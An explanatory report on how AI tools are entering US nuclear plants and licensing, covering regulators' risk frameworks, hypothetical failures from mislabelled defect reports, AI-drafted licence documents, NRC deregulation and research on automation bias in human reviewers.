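Plants tried NIVA for six months before Atomic Canyon offered it to the whole fleet in August, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors, was an early user. Any plant that belongs to the industry bodies can now get it, but some may not use it.

Many of the figures come from companies that sell AI systems. Nuclearn, another AI supplier, claims more than 65 American partners, according to *Действующие ядерные реакторы США подключили к ИИ* (2026). They include NuScale Power, which designs small reactors, so this isn't a count of working plants. Nvidia has invested in Atomic Canyon and also makes the chips that such systems run on. Nuclear Engineering International, which follows Atomic Canyon's account closely, says field tests at Diablo Canyon proved that the AI could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous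 errors, but it gives no error rate or number of test questions. Even 300 correct answers in a row would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 1 answer in 100 is wrong.

The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) was written by people with less commercial interest and is more restrained. In September 2025 most proposed uses were still in trials, but several plants already used AI to sort condition reports. The software rates how serious each defect is, suggests a response and looks for patterns across reports.

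AI for weld inspection was at an earlier stage. An ultrasonic scan produces a huge amount of data, nearly all of it showing sound metal, and a tired inspector can miss a flaw. The software marks the suspicious parts and the inspector decides what they are. Developers are working on software for scans of the places where tubes pass through the top of the reactor vessel, where the leak at Davis-Besse began.

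Instructors have tried using language models to summarise training material and write practice exams. The IAEA also describes how a neural network could replace the part of a training simulator that calculates the nuclear reaction. In a US Energy Department trial, AI turned a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in a day, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*.

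A few tools work with measurements from the reactor itself. According to Nuclear News' *ANS Winter Conference*, Blue Wave AI Labs worked with Constellation and Southern Nuclear to develop one that forecasts how close a boiling water reactor will come to its heat limits, and it won an IAEA innovation award in 2025. In July 2026 Nuclearn (2026) announced a product that combines sensor readings with maintenance records to help engineers diagnose alarms. The company says several plants are running the product and respond to alarms much faster with it, but gives no figures.

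The savings may be smaller than the sellers hope because, as the IAEA points out, part of the benefit is lost if people have to supervise everything an AI tool does. Plant managers who want the full savings therefore have a reason to check the tool's work less.

### What keeps AI away from the controls

A document assistant can't open a valve, because plants keep the office network it runs on separate from the networks that control and protect the reactor. Many use a one-way link, a device that lets sensor readings out but physically can't carry a command back in. A diagnosis tool can then read a pump's temperature but can't start the pump. The IAEA recommends isolating AI from reactor control in any case, so that a failure of one doesn't spread to the other.

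Safety equipment must also be qualified, which means the owner must show that it will work in the heat, steam, radiation or shaking of the accident it is there for, and that its software meets strict standards. The software standards are hard for AI to meet. The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators wrote in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that no method exists for calculating how often an AI component will fail.

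The NRC has no separate licence for AI and looks instead at what a plant does with the technology. Putting a neural network into the protection system would change the plant that the safety report describes, so under rule 50.59 the operator would almost certainly need permission first. Installing a search tool on office computers usually changes nothing in that report, so the operator can do it without asking.

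Responsibility also stays with people. American regulations currently let only licensed operators work the controls that affect the nuclear reaction, and a company that follows bad advice from an AI tool still answers to the NRC for the result. Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, who has cautious customers to reassure, expects humans to go on making operating decisions for a very long time.

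These restrictions prevent AI from acting directly on the plant. They do much less to control its advice, which can still affect a pump when a planner uses it to schedule maintenance and a technician does the work.

### Sorting uses by what happens when they fail

The three regulators' paper does cover advice. Its main idea is to sort uses of AI by how much the AI decides for itself and how much harm a failure could do. The paper is neither a requirement nor official guidance, and approval in one country doesn't bind the other two.

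| | People decide, with help from AI | AI decides, with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | Region one: the most freedom to use AI | Region two: less time to step in, so the model needs regular upkeep |
| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | Region three: people must check the output thoroughly before they act | Region four: there may be no time to check, so the AI must work or a sturdier system must contain the failure |

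The regulators' examples for region three are tools that help to design or maintain safety systems. Their examples for region four include AI that tunes the reactor's control and protection. The same software can belong in different regions, depending on how it is used. A program that sorts reports is in region one if the reports are about the car park, and in region three if they are about emergency pumps.

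Uses of AI that look harmless can also affect safety indirectly. In one of the regulators' examples, AI analyzes the turbine's maintenance records and recommends less maintenance. The turbine isn't a safety system, but when it trips (stops suddenly), the reactor may have to shut down too. Suppose turbine trips force the reactor to shut down once a year, and the automatic shutdown fails 1 time in 100,000. If less maintenance raises the number of these trips to three a year, the expected interval between failed shutdowns falls from 100,000 years to about 33,000, even though the shutdown system hasn't changed.

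Much of the regulators' advice is ordinary nuclear engineering. They want plants to use the simplest technology that will do the job, which often won't be AI. Where AI is used, they want conventional equipment around it to limit what its output can do. They accept some risk where the benefit is clear, such as when a machine takes over handling radioactive material in a sealed box so that a person isn't exposed to the radiation.

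The regulators worry more about the people who supervise AI. Operators can memorise the logic of today's circuits and notice when one malfunctions, but an AI system has no such logic for them to learn. Some may second-guess everything it does, while others may stop checking because it is usually right, and so no longer serve as a backup. The regulators therefore suggest keeping minimum qualifications for jobs that AI assists, even if the work seems to need less skill.

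### What the rules leave out

The Southwest Research Institute examined more than 500 NRC guides for places where AI might not fit, and in October 2024 it reported possible gaps in 71 of them. Dennis (2025) sorts these gaps into eight groups in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*. One group covers manual actions that a guide assumes but doesn't mention. Another covers the conditions that make a control room habitable, which are harder to interpret if nobody is in it.

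Dennis, an NRC data scientist, reported that the staff preferred to write guidance, and that new regulations and no change at all were among their least favoured options. He acknowledged that without guidance, neither an applicant nor a reviewer can easily tell whether an application is complete.

In November 2026 the NRC's website still described its framework as "generally sufficient". Fierce Network's opinion piece *Unregulated nuclear AI is here* accuses the agency of contradicting itself by claiming that its rules are enough while admitting that it has none for AI in power stations. The two statements are compatible, because a general duty to prove that equipment is safe also covers AI. But the duty gives reviewers little help if they have no agreed way to judge the proof.

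The gap is probably more urgent for software that sorts defect reports. When the defects concern safety equipment, the three regulators' scheme places this software in region three, and it needs thorough checking. But the scheme isn't binding, and because the software doesn't change any equipment, a plant may well be able to adopt it without asking the NRC.

Regulators have also rehearsed a harder example, an imaginary AI system that monitors a plant's live data for anything unusual. About 30 regulators, operators and suppliers met in Toronto in October 2025 to work through a mock safety case for it, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *AI in nuclear operations*. The results appear in the agency's 2026 *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*.

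The participants thought that such a system could detect trouble early and save money. They wanted it to explain its warnings in a form that people can audit, but concluded that explanations aren't enough where safety depends on its output. The plant still needs other layers of protection. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), one suggestion was to compare the AI's output with fixed rules or a physics model.

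They also discussed using AI to justify running closer to a plant's limits. Suppose a component must stay below 350°C, and the plant runs it at 330°C because its temperature calculation could be off by 15 degrees. If an AI model is said to be accurate within 5 degrees, the owner might decide to run the component at 340°C. But if the model's estimate is 12 degrees too low, the component actually reaches 352°C. With the same error at the old setting, it would have reached 342°C. The owner has reduced the safety margin by relying on the model's claimed accuracy, which is what most needs to be proven.

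### How one wrong label could disable a pump

An AI tool with no connection to a plant's controls could still disable a safety pump. For example, a hypothetical plant has two emergency pumps, A and B, and uses AI to sort its condition reports.

1. A technician reports "slight oil on floor near pump B". A seal on the pump's bearing has begun to fail.
2. The assistant labels the report as housekeeping, because most earlier reports with similar wording ended with somebody wiping the floor.
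3. A planner schedules the job for twelve weeks later instead of that week.
4. In week ten the grid fails. Pump B starts, runs for two hours and seizes when its bearing runs dry.
5. Pump A has to cool the core alone.

If each pump normally fails on 1 demand in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail on 1 demand in 10,000. Once the leak is bad enough to stop pump B, the plant depends on pump A, and the chance of having no working pump rises to 1 in 100. If pump A is out for maintenance at that point, the plant has no working pump.

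Several checks could have stopped the error.

| Check | How it could catch the error | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Technician | Sees the label and objects | Has moved on to another job |
| Licensed operator | Asks whether the pump could still run for days | Sees "housekeeping" first and reads quickly |
| Managers' meeting | Gives the repair a higher priority | Discusses only the reports labelled as serious |
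| Planner | Wonders why there is oil near a safety pump | Has no reason to reopen a settled question |
| Comparison of reports | Finds other leaks from the same batch of seals | Leaves out reports labelled as housekeeping |
| Routine pump test | Shows the bearing getting hot | Lasts one hour, and the bearing lasts two |
| NRC resident inspector | Picks out the report or notices the oil | Can look at only a sample |

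The 72-hour limit on running with one pump out of service doesn't help either, because the 72 hours start only when somebody declares the pump unavailable.

Of the seven checks, those by the operator, the managers, the planner and the people comparing reports may all start from the same label. A wrong label could then mislead all of them, just as the wrong grease can disable two pumps. The pump test and the inspector's walk around the plant don't depend on the label, so they are more valuable than another signature on the form. The IAEA says that a person who accepts every recommendation isn't serving as a backstop.

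The plant could make the other checks more independent with little extra work. The operator could assess each report before seeing the label, and the plant could let the assistant raise a priority set by a person but never lower it. Staff could also reread a random sample of the reports labelled as minor. If there are 5,000 of these a year, rereading 1 in 20 means 250 reports, or about five a week. If 1 label in 100 is wrong, the sample should contain two or three errors. That is enough to show that the assistant has a problem, but the chance of catching the report on pump B this way is only 5 per cent.

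### The same mistake at fifty plants

If fifty plants use the same AI assistant, it may misread the same description of an oil leak at all of them, whereas a human reviewer's mistake would affect one plant. The three regulators give this kind of shared error as an example of a common-cause failure, which could affect several reactor sites at once.

Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a plant's sorting method misjudges a certain kind of leak. With fifty separate methods, the expected number of plants that get it wrong is

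50 × 0.01 = 0.5,

and it would be extraordinary for even ten to do so together. One shared assistant gives the same average in a different way: 99 times in 100 no plant is wrong, and once in 100 all fifty are. Local settings and local staff would make the real pattern less extreme.

Fifty wrong labels would probably do more harm by keeping plants from learning about a shared fault than by causing accidents, because the plants wouldn't all lose power on the same day. Comparing leak reports from several plants can reveal a bad batch of seals, but not if every plant has filed its leak under housekeeping. A plant gains little by asking a second assistant if both run on the same underlying model.

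Sharing an assistant also has advantages. Once someone finds an error, the supplier can correct it everywhere, and a good search tool can bring up an obscure event at another plant, such as the stuck valve that the Three Mile Island crew had never heard about. A plant can keep these benefits and limit the danger by using the shared assistant to search and having its own staff decide how serious a defect is. Suppliers should also send updates to a few plants first, as CrowdStrike learned to do.

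### Reactors that run themselves

A reactor's protection system already shuts the reactor down without human action when a reading passes a fixed limit. The three regulators call this automation. They use "autonomy" for a system that can respond to situations nobody programmed it for.

The demand for autonomy comes largely from developers of microreactors, very small reactors intended for places such as mines, military bases and remote towns. Staff account for a much larger share of costs at these reactors than at large plants. Filling one operator's post around the clock takes about five people. If each costs $200,000 a year, the post costs $1 million. At a 1,000-megawatt plant running 90 per cent of the time, that is about 13 cents per megawatt-hour. At a 5-megawatt reactor running as much of the time, it is about $25 per megawatt-hour, which could easily decide whether anyone buys the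 electricity.

A reactor can run unattended without AI. If it is small enough to cool itself after a shutdown, simple automatic controls may be enough. Developers who want a learned model to make the decisions would find that much harder to justify, because the model would fall into region four. The three regulators expect AI to be very difficult to justify for some uses because the consequences of failure would be so serious.

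A developer that announces such a system is also still far from getting it approved. Microsoft and Nvidia have a joint project to apply AI to every stage of a plant's life, from choosing the site to running the reactor, but the project doesn't itself authorise AI to run a reactor. The NRC's November 2026 account of its preparations for AI covers research, workshops and work with other countries, but no approval for AI to run a power reactor. Even if the agency adopts its proposal for more flexible licensing of control-room staff, a developer would still have to prove that the AI could do their work.

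The IAEA describes a gradual route in which a system first makes recommendations while people run the plant as usual. If it performs well, it takes on more tasks under supervision, and eventually it might work alone. This is sensible, provided somebody decides in advance what counts as good performance. But a long trial may include no real emergencies, and if operators correct the system's mistakes without reporting them, it will look more reliable than it is.

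## Are AI and its demand for electricity loosening nuclear safety practice?

AI can also affect a reactor's safety before anyone builds it. Developers are testing AI tools that write the documents regulators rely on. AI data centres' demand for electricity has become a reason for the American government to approve reactors faster.

### A licence chapter in a day

In a trial by the US Department of Energy (2026), an AI tool called Gordian produced a 208-page chapter of a licence application in a day. The department ran the trial with two national laboratories, Microsoft and Gordian's developer, Everstar. Specialists had already written a preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor under the department's own rules. Gordian converted it into the form that the NRC expects and flagged missing information. The department estimates that a team of people would have needed four to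 six weeks to do this.

Gordian searches the source documents for relevant passages, then writes text that cites them. Experts wrote instructions for each step, including what every section must contain and how the tool should check itself, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). This process makes invented facts less likely and lets readers look up the source of a statement.

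One expert then checked the chapter for accuracy, omissions, consistency, grammar and structure, and found it about as good as a "Revision 0" document, or first draft. The department praised the chapter's rigour but published no error rate, and it was still developing a way to score the tool. The single day covers only the writing, so a fair comparison would add the time people need to check and correct each version.

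The department did disclose one kind of mistake: Gordian sometimes confused a safety limit with a normal operating range. Suppose a reactor's coolant normally stays between 60 and 65 bar and must never exceed 75. A draft that gives 75 as the top of the normal range would let operators run the reactor with no safety margin. Because 75 does appear in the correct source document, a reviewer who checks only that the figure is there will find nothing wrong.

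A small error rate also matters more in a long document. Say that each page contains ten statements that could be wrong, that 1 in 200 is wrong, and that reviewers find nine errors out of ten. The 208-page chapter would start with about ten errors and keep one. An application of 10,000 pages would keep

10,000 × 10 × 1/200 × 1/10 = 50 errors.

Human authors make mistakes too, so the trial doesn't show that AI is worse. It doesn't show that AI is as good, either.

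### What engineers learn by writing

Guerra and Khlaaf argued against this use of AI in a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big AI companies. Their argument has four steps.

1. The purpose of licensing is that the people responsible for a reactor understand its dangers and control them. They gain that understanding by working out why the plant is safe and comparing possible designs.
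2. A language model can produce the document without anyone doing this work.
3. Language models make mistakes, and in a safety document even a tiny one can spread through the design and contribute to a serious accident.
4. The text reads well and looks as if it follows the rules, so it can hide both the mistakes and the lack of understanding. Even expert reviewers tend to trust it.

They conclude that AI could make plants less safe without saving time, because properly checking a document written with AI would probably take longer than writing it without AI.

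The point about understanding is the strongest because it would hold even if the model never made a mistake. An engineer who has to write that two emergency pumps fail independently may check and discover that they stand in the same room, whereas a model can copy the sentence from another plant's application. Guerra and Khlaaf found an extreme example in a Microsoft proposal, in which the user asks a model to explain a water intake diagram from a plant's own application. They reply that nobody who needs this explained should be working on a nuclear licence.

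This argument applies less to the Energy Department's trial, because specialists had already analysed the reactor and Gordian put their analysis into a different form. But the department hopes to use the method later to write preliminary safety analyses, and engineers could then lose the work that teaches them how their plant might fail.

The evidence about mistakes and time is weaker. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a test in which two leading models answered fewer than half of the factual questions correctly, but those models date from 2024, and Gordian works from documents that people give it. On time, they cite a METR study in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower, but the tools dated from early 2025, and programming differs from writing a safety analysis. Reactors also have margins and several layers of protection, so it is an exaggeration to suggest that any slip could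 be catastrophic. A few mistakes do matter that much, such as wrongly assuming that two pumps fail independently, which can make the risk of losing both look eleven times smaller than it is.

Guerra and Khlaaf also rely on a 2025 review by two NASA researchers, who found no study of how automation affects the people supervising the writing of safety arguments. The researchers warned that AI changes the human's job in a way that "might set the human up to fail". The lack of studies is a problem for both sides, because nobody has shown whether automation makes the checking worse.

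### The reply that experts check everything

The Energy Department says that "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". NRC officials take a similar view of their own agency's use of AI. Nicholas Buggs, an NRC technology manager, told a symposium that specialists always check the output, FedScoop reported. Caroline Carusone, the agency's chief AI officer, wants employees to know how to challenge a result and when human judgment must prevail, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. When a company uses AI in its application to the NRC, she wants the agency to understand what evidence the AI supports and how the AI could fail.

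This is a good answer to the worry about mistakes if the checking works, which experiments would need to test. It answers the worry about understanding less fully, because a student who follows a proof in a textbook learns something, but usually less than one who has had to find it.

AI may also do some of the checking. The Energy Department plans an AI reviewer that will compare AI-written documents with NRC guidance, and the NRC is exploring AI for its own licensing work. If these tools share a model, they could all miss the same misreading of a rule. The department could test its reviewers at little expense by planting known mistakes in a draft, such as replacing one limit with another, and publishing how many they find.

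### An order to go faster

Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, cites urgent demand for electricity from AI, data centres and industrial growth as one reason for changing the rules, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). AI isn't the only cause, because Congress had already told the NRC in 2024 to license new reactors more efficiently.

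Faster licensing can't meet the AI companies' most urgent demand. Guerra and Khlaaf report that these companies want another 5 to 50 gigawatts by 2028. A large reactor supplies about 1 gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop, so even if the NRC approved fifty reactors tomorrow, they couldn't be finished by 2028.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, on reform of the NRC, on 23 May 2025. It gives the agency at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and run a new reactor of any type. It also orders a complete revision of the agency's regulations, with final rules due within 18 months, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The deadline for final rules passed on 23 November 2026 with important rules unfinished. The table shows the status of the rules in early December and the dates expected in a September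 timetable by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

| Subject of the rule | Status | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated requirements | Final, January 2026 | Removes rules the NRC considers unnecessary, including parts of the one on aircraft crashes |
| Reactors tested by the Energy Department or the military | Final, October 2026 | Lets companies reuse test data and analyses in a commercial application |
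| Legal challenges to a licence | Final, November 2026 | Sets strict deadlines for hearings |
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Takes effect in February 2027 unless significant objections arrive by 17 December | Limits what the committee reviews |
| Environmental reviews | Proposed; final rule expected February 2027 | Revises how the NRC carries out these reviews |
| Radiation protection | Proposed; final rule expected February 2027 | Ends the general duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable |
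| Reactor licensing, oversight and siting | Proposed, July 2026 | Includes wider use of calculated risk to justify changes at a plant |

Smaller final rules cover legal procedure and requests for information, Power Magazine reported in May 2026.

Most of the final rules change how the NRC reviews a reactor, not how safe the reactor has to be. The aircraft rule is an exception, since it required designers of new reactors to study the effects of a crash. The rule on legal challenges is milder than proposed. The NRC dropped a plan to limit representation by non-lawyers, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), so a local group can still make its case without hiring a lawyer.

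The advisory committee will no longer routinely review licence renewals or examine the NRC's safety research every three years, The Vanguard USA reported. It also loses the right to propose a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. The NRC can still ask it for a particular review, but a committee that has to wait to be asked is less likely to raise a danger that nobody else has noticed. The NRC estimates the savings at about $390,000 a year, which a 1,000-megawatt plant earns in roughly ten hours at $40 per megawatt-hour.

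The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the rule, and the committee was already concentrating on new and unusual features. That focus makes sense for a new coolant or fuel, but it could miss problems in familiar equipment, such as the kind of valve involved in the accident at Three Mile Island.

White House officials now also review the NRC's rules. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that this takes away the agency's independence and lets politicians impose positions that the agency might have judged unsafe. Elected politicians have a legitimate say in how much risk a country accepts. But they also want electricity quickly, and an independent regulator exists partly to resist that pressure.

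### Is staying under the limit enough?

American rules limit radiation doses, generally to 5 rem a year for a worker and 0.1 rem a year for a member of the public. For about 50 years they have also required companies to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). A plant might do this by adding shielding, or by rehearsing a repair so that workers spend less time near a radioactive pipe.

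ALARA is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is completely safe. High doses clearly cause cancer, but the effects of low doses are much harder to study because about 40 per cent of Americans develop cancer at some point anyway. In his order, Trump called both the model and ALARA flawed. The NRC kept the model but proposed dropping ALARA.

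Nieh compares ALARA to a 55-mile-an-hour road where drivers must also go as slowly as reasonably achievable, and asks whether that means 50, 45 or 25. Emily Caffrey, a radiation physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, agrees that the standard is ambiguous and says it pushed companies into ever stricter measures. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replies that without the standard, companies lose an incentive to protect people.

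The comparison with driving doesn't fully support Nieh's argument, because many American states require drivers to go slower than the posted limit when conditions call for it. Guerra and Khlaaf point out that ALARA already takes cost into account and doesn't demand the lowest possible dose. They accept that people may apply it too strictly, but would correct that without abandoning the principle.

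The NRC's own model shows what is at stake. A common international estimate is that 100 rem adds about 5 percentage points to a person's risk of dying of cancer. A worker who received the full 5 rem every year for 20 years would reach

20 × 5 = 100 rem,

and so have that added risk. Someone who received a tenth as much would have an added risk of about half a percentage point. The limit alone therefore allows a risk that few employers would accept in an office.

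The NRC doesn't expect doses to rise that far. It wants to replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which precautions become stricter as doses approach the limits (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). Nieh expects little change at existing plants. Even so, it is odd to keep a model in which every reduction in dose helps while dropping the general duty to reduce doses. Requiring companies to spend up to a fixed sum for each rem avoided would resolve most of the ambiguity and keep the duty.

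### Reactors that start outside the NRC

The Energy Department now authorises some experimental reactors itself. Under its Reactor Pilot Program, companies can build test reactors outside the national laboratories without an NRC licence, and the department promises a faster route to a commercial licence later. It opened a test site for microreactors in Idaho in April 2026. Oklo, one of the companies in the pilot programme, is backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman. The NRC rejected an application from Oklo in 2022 because the application didn't contain enough information.

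The October 2026 rule connects these tests to commercial licensing. Applicants must still meet every NRC requirement and explain any differences in design, site or hazards between the test reactor and the commercial plant, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. Critics fear that the NRC will come to rely on the other departments' judgment. The agency replies that the rule doesn't allow it to skip its own review.

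Test reactors are a good idea in principle. A company can stop the pumps and measure whether the core cools as the computer model predicted. But a successful test says very little about rare accidents. If ten test reactors ran for two years each without core damage, they would have 20 reactor-years between them. By the rule of dividing 3 by the amount of testing, this would show with 95 per cent confidence only that core damage happens less often than

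3 ÷ 20 = 0.15 times per reactor-year,

or about once in seven years. The American benchmark is once in 10,000. The NRC therefore still has to examine the analysis behind the design, however well the test went.

### Missing reasons in new applications

In March, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told Nieh in *Lessons Learned from ACRS Reviews of New Reactor Applications* (2026) that some companies were changing or even deleting design criteria without enough technical justification. Changing the criteria can be legitimate, since about half of the original ones don't suit reactors cooled by something other than ordinary water. But the committee warned that doing so without enough justification could weaken defence in depth and make an accident more likely for designs with little operating experience.

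The committee also found that some technical reports, which companies submit before the application, contained mainly concepts or plans. Such reports give an impression of progress but use up reviewers' time. Some applications left out important details, such as accident analyses, so NRC staff had to look for them in separate documents. The committee added that computer models have improved but designers still need reliable data to check them.

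One member, Robert Martin, said in his own comments that companies differ in how they treat very rare accidents when they add up the total risk. If an analyst leaves out accidents below a fixed frequency, he noted, a reader may not be able to tell which dangers are missing from the total, or why.

José Reyes (2026), in *When Move Fast Meets Nuclear Safety Culture in the Age of AI*, sees the letter as a sign of a clash between two cultures. He is co-founder and chief technology officer of NuScale, which designs small reactors. Technology companies, he writes, often release a simple product and improve it later, but nobody can release a "beta version" of a commercial reactor. A technology executive may ask for a schedule based on how fast software grows, he says, while a nuclear engineer answers with test programmes and NRC reviews. He also criticises parts of his own industry for taking more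 than a decade to move from paper to digital systems.

Reyes has a commercial interest in this account. NuScale already has NRC approval for its designs and has paid for years of testing, so it benefits if customers think newer rivals are skipping steps. The committee named no offenders and didn't mention technology companies as a cause. NuScale's own applications were among those the committee had reviewed. Reyes may be right about the clash, but a small reactor company could also submit a thin application because it lacks money or experience.

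### What a faster review saves

The NRC took 42 months to review NuScale's first design, a 50-megawatt reactor, and 22 months to review a 77-megawatt version. Suppose a customer had been waiting to build six of the larger reactors, a plant of about 460 megawatts. Running 90 per cent of the time, it would produce about 6 terawatt-hours in the 20 months saved. By Markandya and Wilkinson's estimates of deaths from air pollution, replacing coal with that electricity would prevent about 150 deaths, and replacing gas about 18. A slow review also costs the company money, because it has to pay its engineers and the NRC's hourly fees before it can sell any electricity.

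The shorter review doesn't show that the NRC can halve the time for every design. NuScale developed its second reactor from the first, and the advisory committee says that reviews go much faster when reviewers can concentrate on the changes. The executive order can't explain the improvement either, because the committee finished its report on the second design two days before Trump signed the order. A company with a well-documented design could already get a fairly quick answer under the old rules.

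Guerra and Khlaaf report that, during the first review, NRC staff discovered that NuScale's emergency cooling could leave parts of the water short of boron, which the reactor needed to stay shut down after an accident. A hurried reviewer might not have looked for this problem, because a reactor that cools itself without pumps sounds safe.

Some delays have little to do with finding such faults. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) traces many of the longest delays to the NRC's own choices, such as the format of hearings and the order in which managers and lawyers review a document. These steps are the best place to start saving time, because the agency can shorten them without giving its engineers less time to study the reactor.

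Experienced reviewers are harder to replace. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the NRC had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs. If AI also lets companies write applications in days, the remaining staff will have more pages to read by a fixed deadline.

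## How well do experts catch the mistakes of an AI they work with?

The US Department of Energy expects experts to check licence documents written by AI. How much protection this gives depends on how many mistakes the experts find. Psychologists have measured this since the 1990s, mostly with pilots, doctors and students, and hardly at all with people who review nuclear safety documents. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) collected the older results and asked whether such reviewers will notice when the AI is wrong, as he assumes it sometimes will be. Stein is director of nuclear energy innovation at the Breakthrough Institute, an American research group that favours nuclear power, and he thinks the benefits of AI in safety review are worth pursuing.

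### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias leads people to make two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is following wrong advice when better evidence is available. For example, an AI tool reports that a pump's bearing is failing, and the crew takes the pump out of service without noticing that its temperature and vibration are normal. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, if a bearing overheats and the tool gives no warning, the crew may miss the problem because nobody looks at the thermometer.

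Both errors become more likely as people grow complacent, checking less because the system has been reliable. Some complacency is sensible, since nobody has time to check everything. A complacent reviewer would still find the mistake if she looked, but one who has lost skill through lack of practice might miss it even when she checks.

People also miss things without an automated system, so it isn't obvious that the system causes the omissions. *Automation*, a report for NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment that separated the system's effect from ordinary lapses. Eighty students did a simple flying task, using a joystick to follow a target while they watched four gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced when a gauge or the map needed a response, and the other half had to notice for themselves. Skitka told the students with the aid that it could be wrong but that the gauges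 and map were always right.

The aid flagged most of the 100 events but failed to flag 6. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.18, so having the aid made students more than ten times as likely to miss them.

The students with the aid still did better overall than students without it, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84. A manager might well be right to keep the aid, but one who saw only these totals would not know that it made students worse at handling the events it missed.

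The aid also gave six false instructions. The students obeyed nearly four of them on average, although the correct information was on the same screen. Almost a quarter obeyed all six, and only one student obeyed none.

### Pilots and a false engine fire

Students have little at stake in a laboratory game, so Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and two colleagues also tested professional pilots in a simulator. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the researchers reminded the pilots before the flights that five other indicators would show a real engine fire. Virtually all the pilots still shut the engine down when the aircraft's alert system falsely reported a fire.

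On a questionnaire after the trial, the same pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to keep the engine running. (In Stein's account, they said this beforehand.) They knew this rule but did not follow it, so an expert's description of how she would handle a bad alert is poor evidence of what she will do.

How a system presents its advice also matters. Aviation Today reports a separate experiment in which 75 per cent of crews with an electronic checklist shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of pilots with paper checklists.

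The pilots may have looked at the other instruments and trusted the computer more, or they may never have looked. Skitka tested this with written scenarios, one of them about a reactor. Sixty-one students imagined being shift supervisors whose computer and gauges disagreed about whether the core was overheating. The scenario gave them both readings and stated how reliable each source was, and they showed no overall preference for the computer. In the flying task, participants had to look for the contrary evidence themselves, so Skitka concluded that people make errors of commission mostly because they fail to check.

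The students did, however, tend to side with whichever source called for a shutdown, especially if an overheating core could release radioactivity. This preference is similar to the conservative bias that INPO asks for, but it gives no protection when the computer wrongly reports that all is well and nobody reads the gauges.

In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people, after the system wrongly classed the aircraft as threats. According to a later analysis cited by Stein, this happened because the crews trusted the system more than was warranted, and that trust came more from training and organisational culture than from the individual crews.

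### Doctors and wrong computer readings

Medicine has the largest set of controlled experiments. Much of the older work concerns electrocardiograms (ECGs), traces of the heart's electrical activity that computers have interpreted for decades. In a 2003 study by Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, trainee doctors read 57 per cent of findings correctly without help, but 48 per cent when the researchers gave them computer readings that were deliberately wrong.

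The doctors were getting many of these findings wrong anyway, so they had fewer correct answers to lose, which makes a nine-point drop more serious than it may seem. A hospital also can't rely on doctors to flag the doubtful cases. *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017) found that readers' confidence in their ECG interpretations was only weakly related to how good those interpretations were.

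In experiments, researchers plant far more errors than doctors would normally meet. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* avoids this problem by studying ordinary clinics in one Swedish region. The software had diagnosed one of two heart-rhythm disorders in 988 patients, and it was wrong about 89 of them. Primary care doctors left 36 of the 89 errors (about 40 per cent) uncorrected, and 12 patients received blood-thinning drugs that they didn't need. The researchers worked from patient records, so the count may be slightly off.

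The most informative trial of newer AI is by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), who gave 457 American clinicians written cases of hospital patients. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time, according to *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*. Stein gives the effects of adding an AI model's advice:

| Advice | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| From an accurate AI model | up 2.9 to 4.4 |
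| From a systematically biased model | down 11.3 |
| From a biased model that explained its answers | down 9.1 |

The explanations were meant to help clinicians see that the model was reasoning badly. The difference between 11.3 and 9.1 could easily be due to chance, so the trial gives no good evidence that the explanations worked. Other forms of explanation might help more, but buyers shouldn't treat the fact that a system explains its answers as proof that users will spot its errors.

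These figures also show why a hospital might still want the AI. Suppose that a share *p* of the advice is as harmful as the biased model's and the rest is as useful as the accurate model's. The harm outweighs the benefit only if

11.3 × *p* > 2.9 × (1 − *p*),

which means that *p* is above about 20 per cent. A model that misleads in 1 case out of 20 would therefore raise average accuracy. This is a strong argument for using AI where errors cost roughly the same and fall on different people at random. It is weaker for a reactor, because an average gives a mislabelled gate in the car park the same weight as a mislabelled valve on an emergency pump.

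### How much does experience help?

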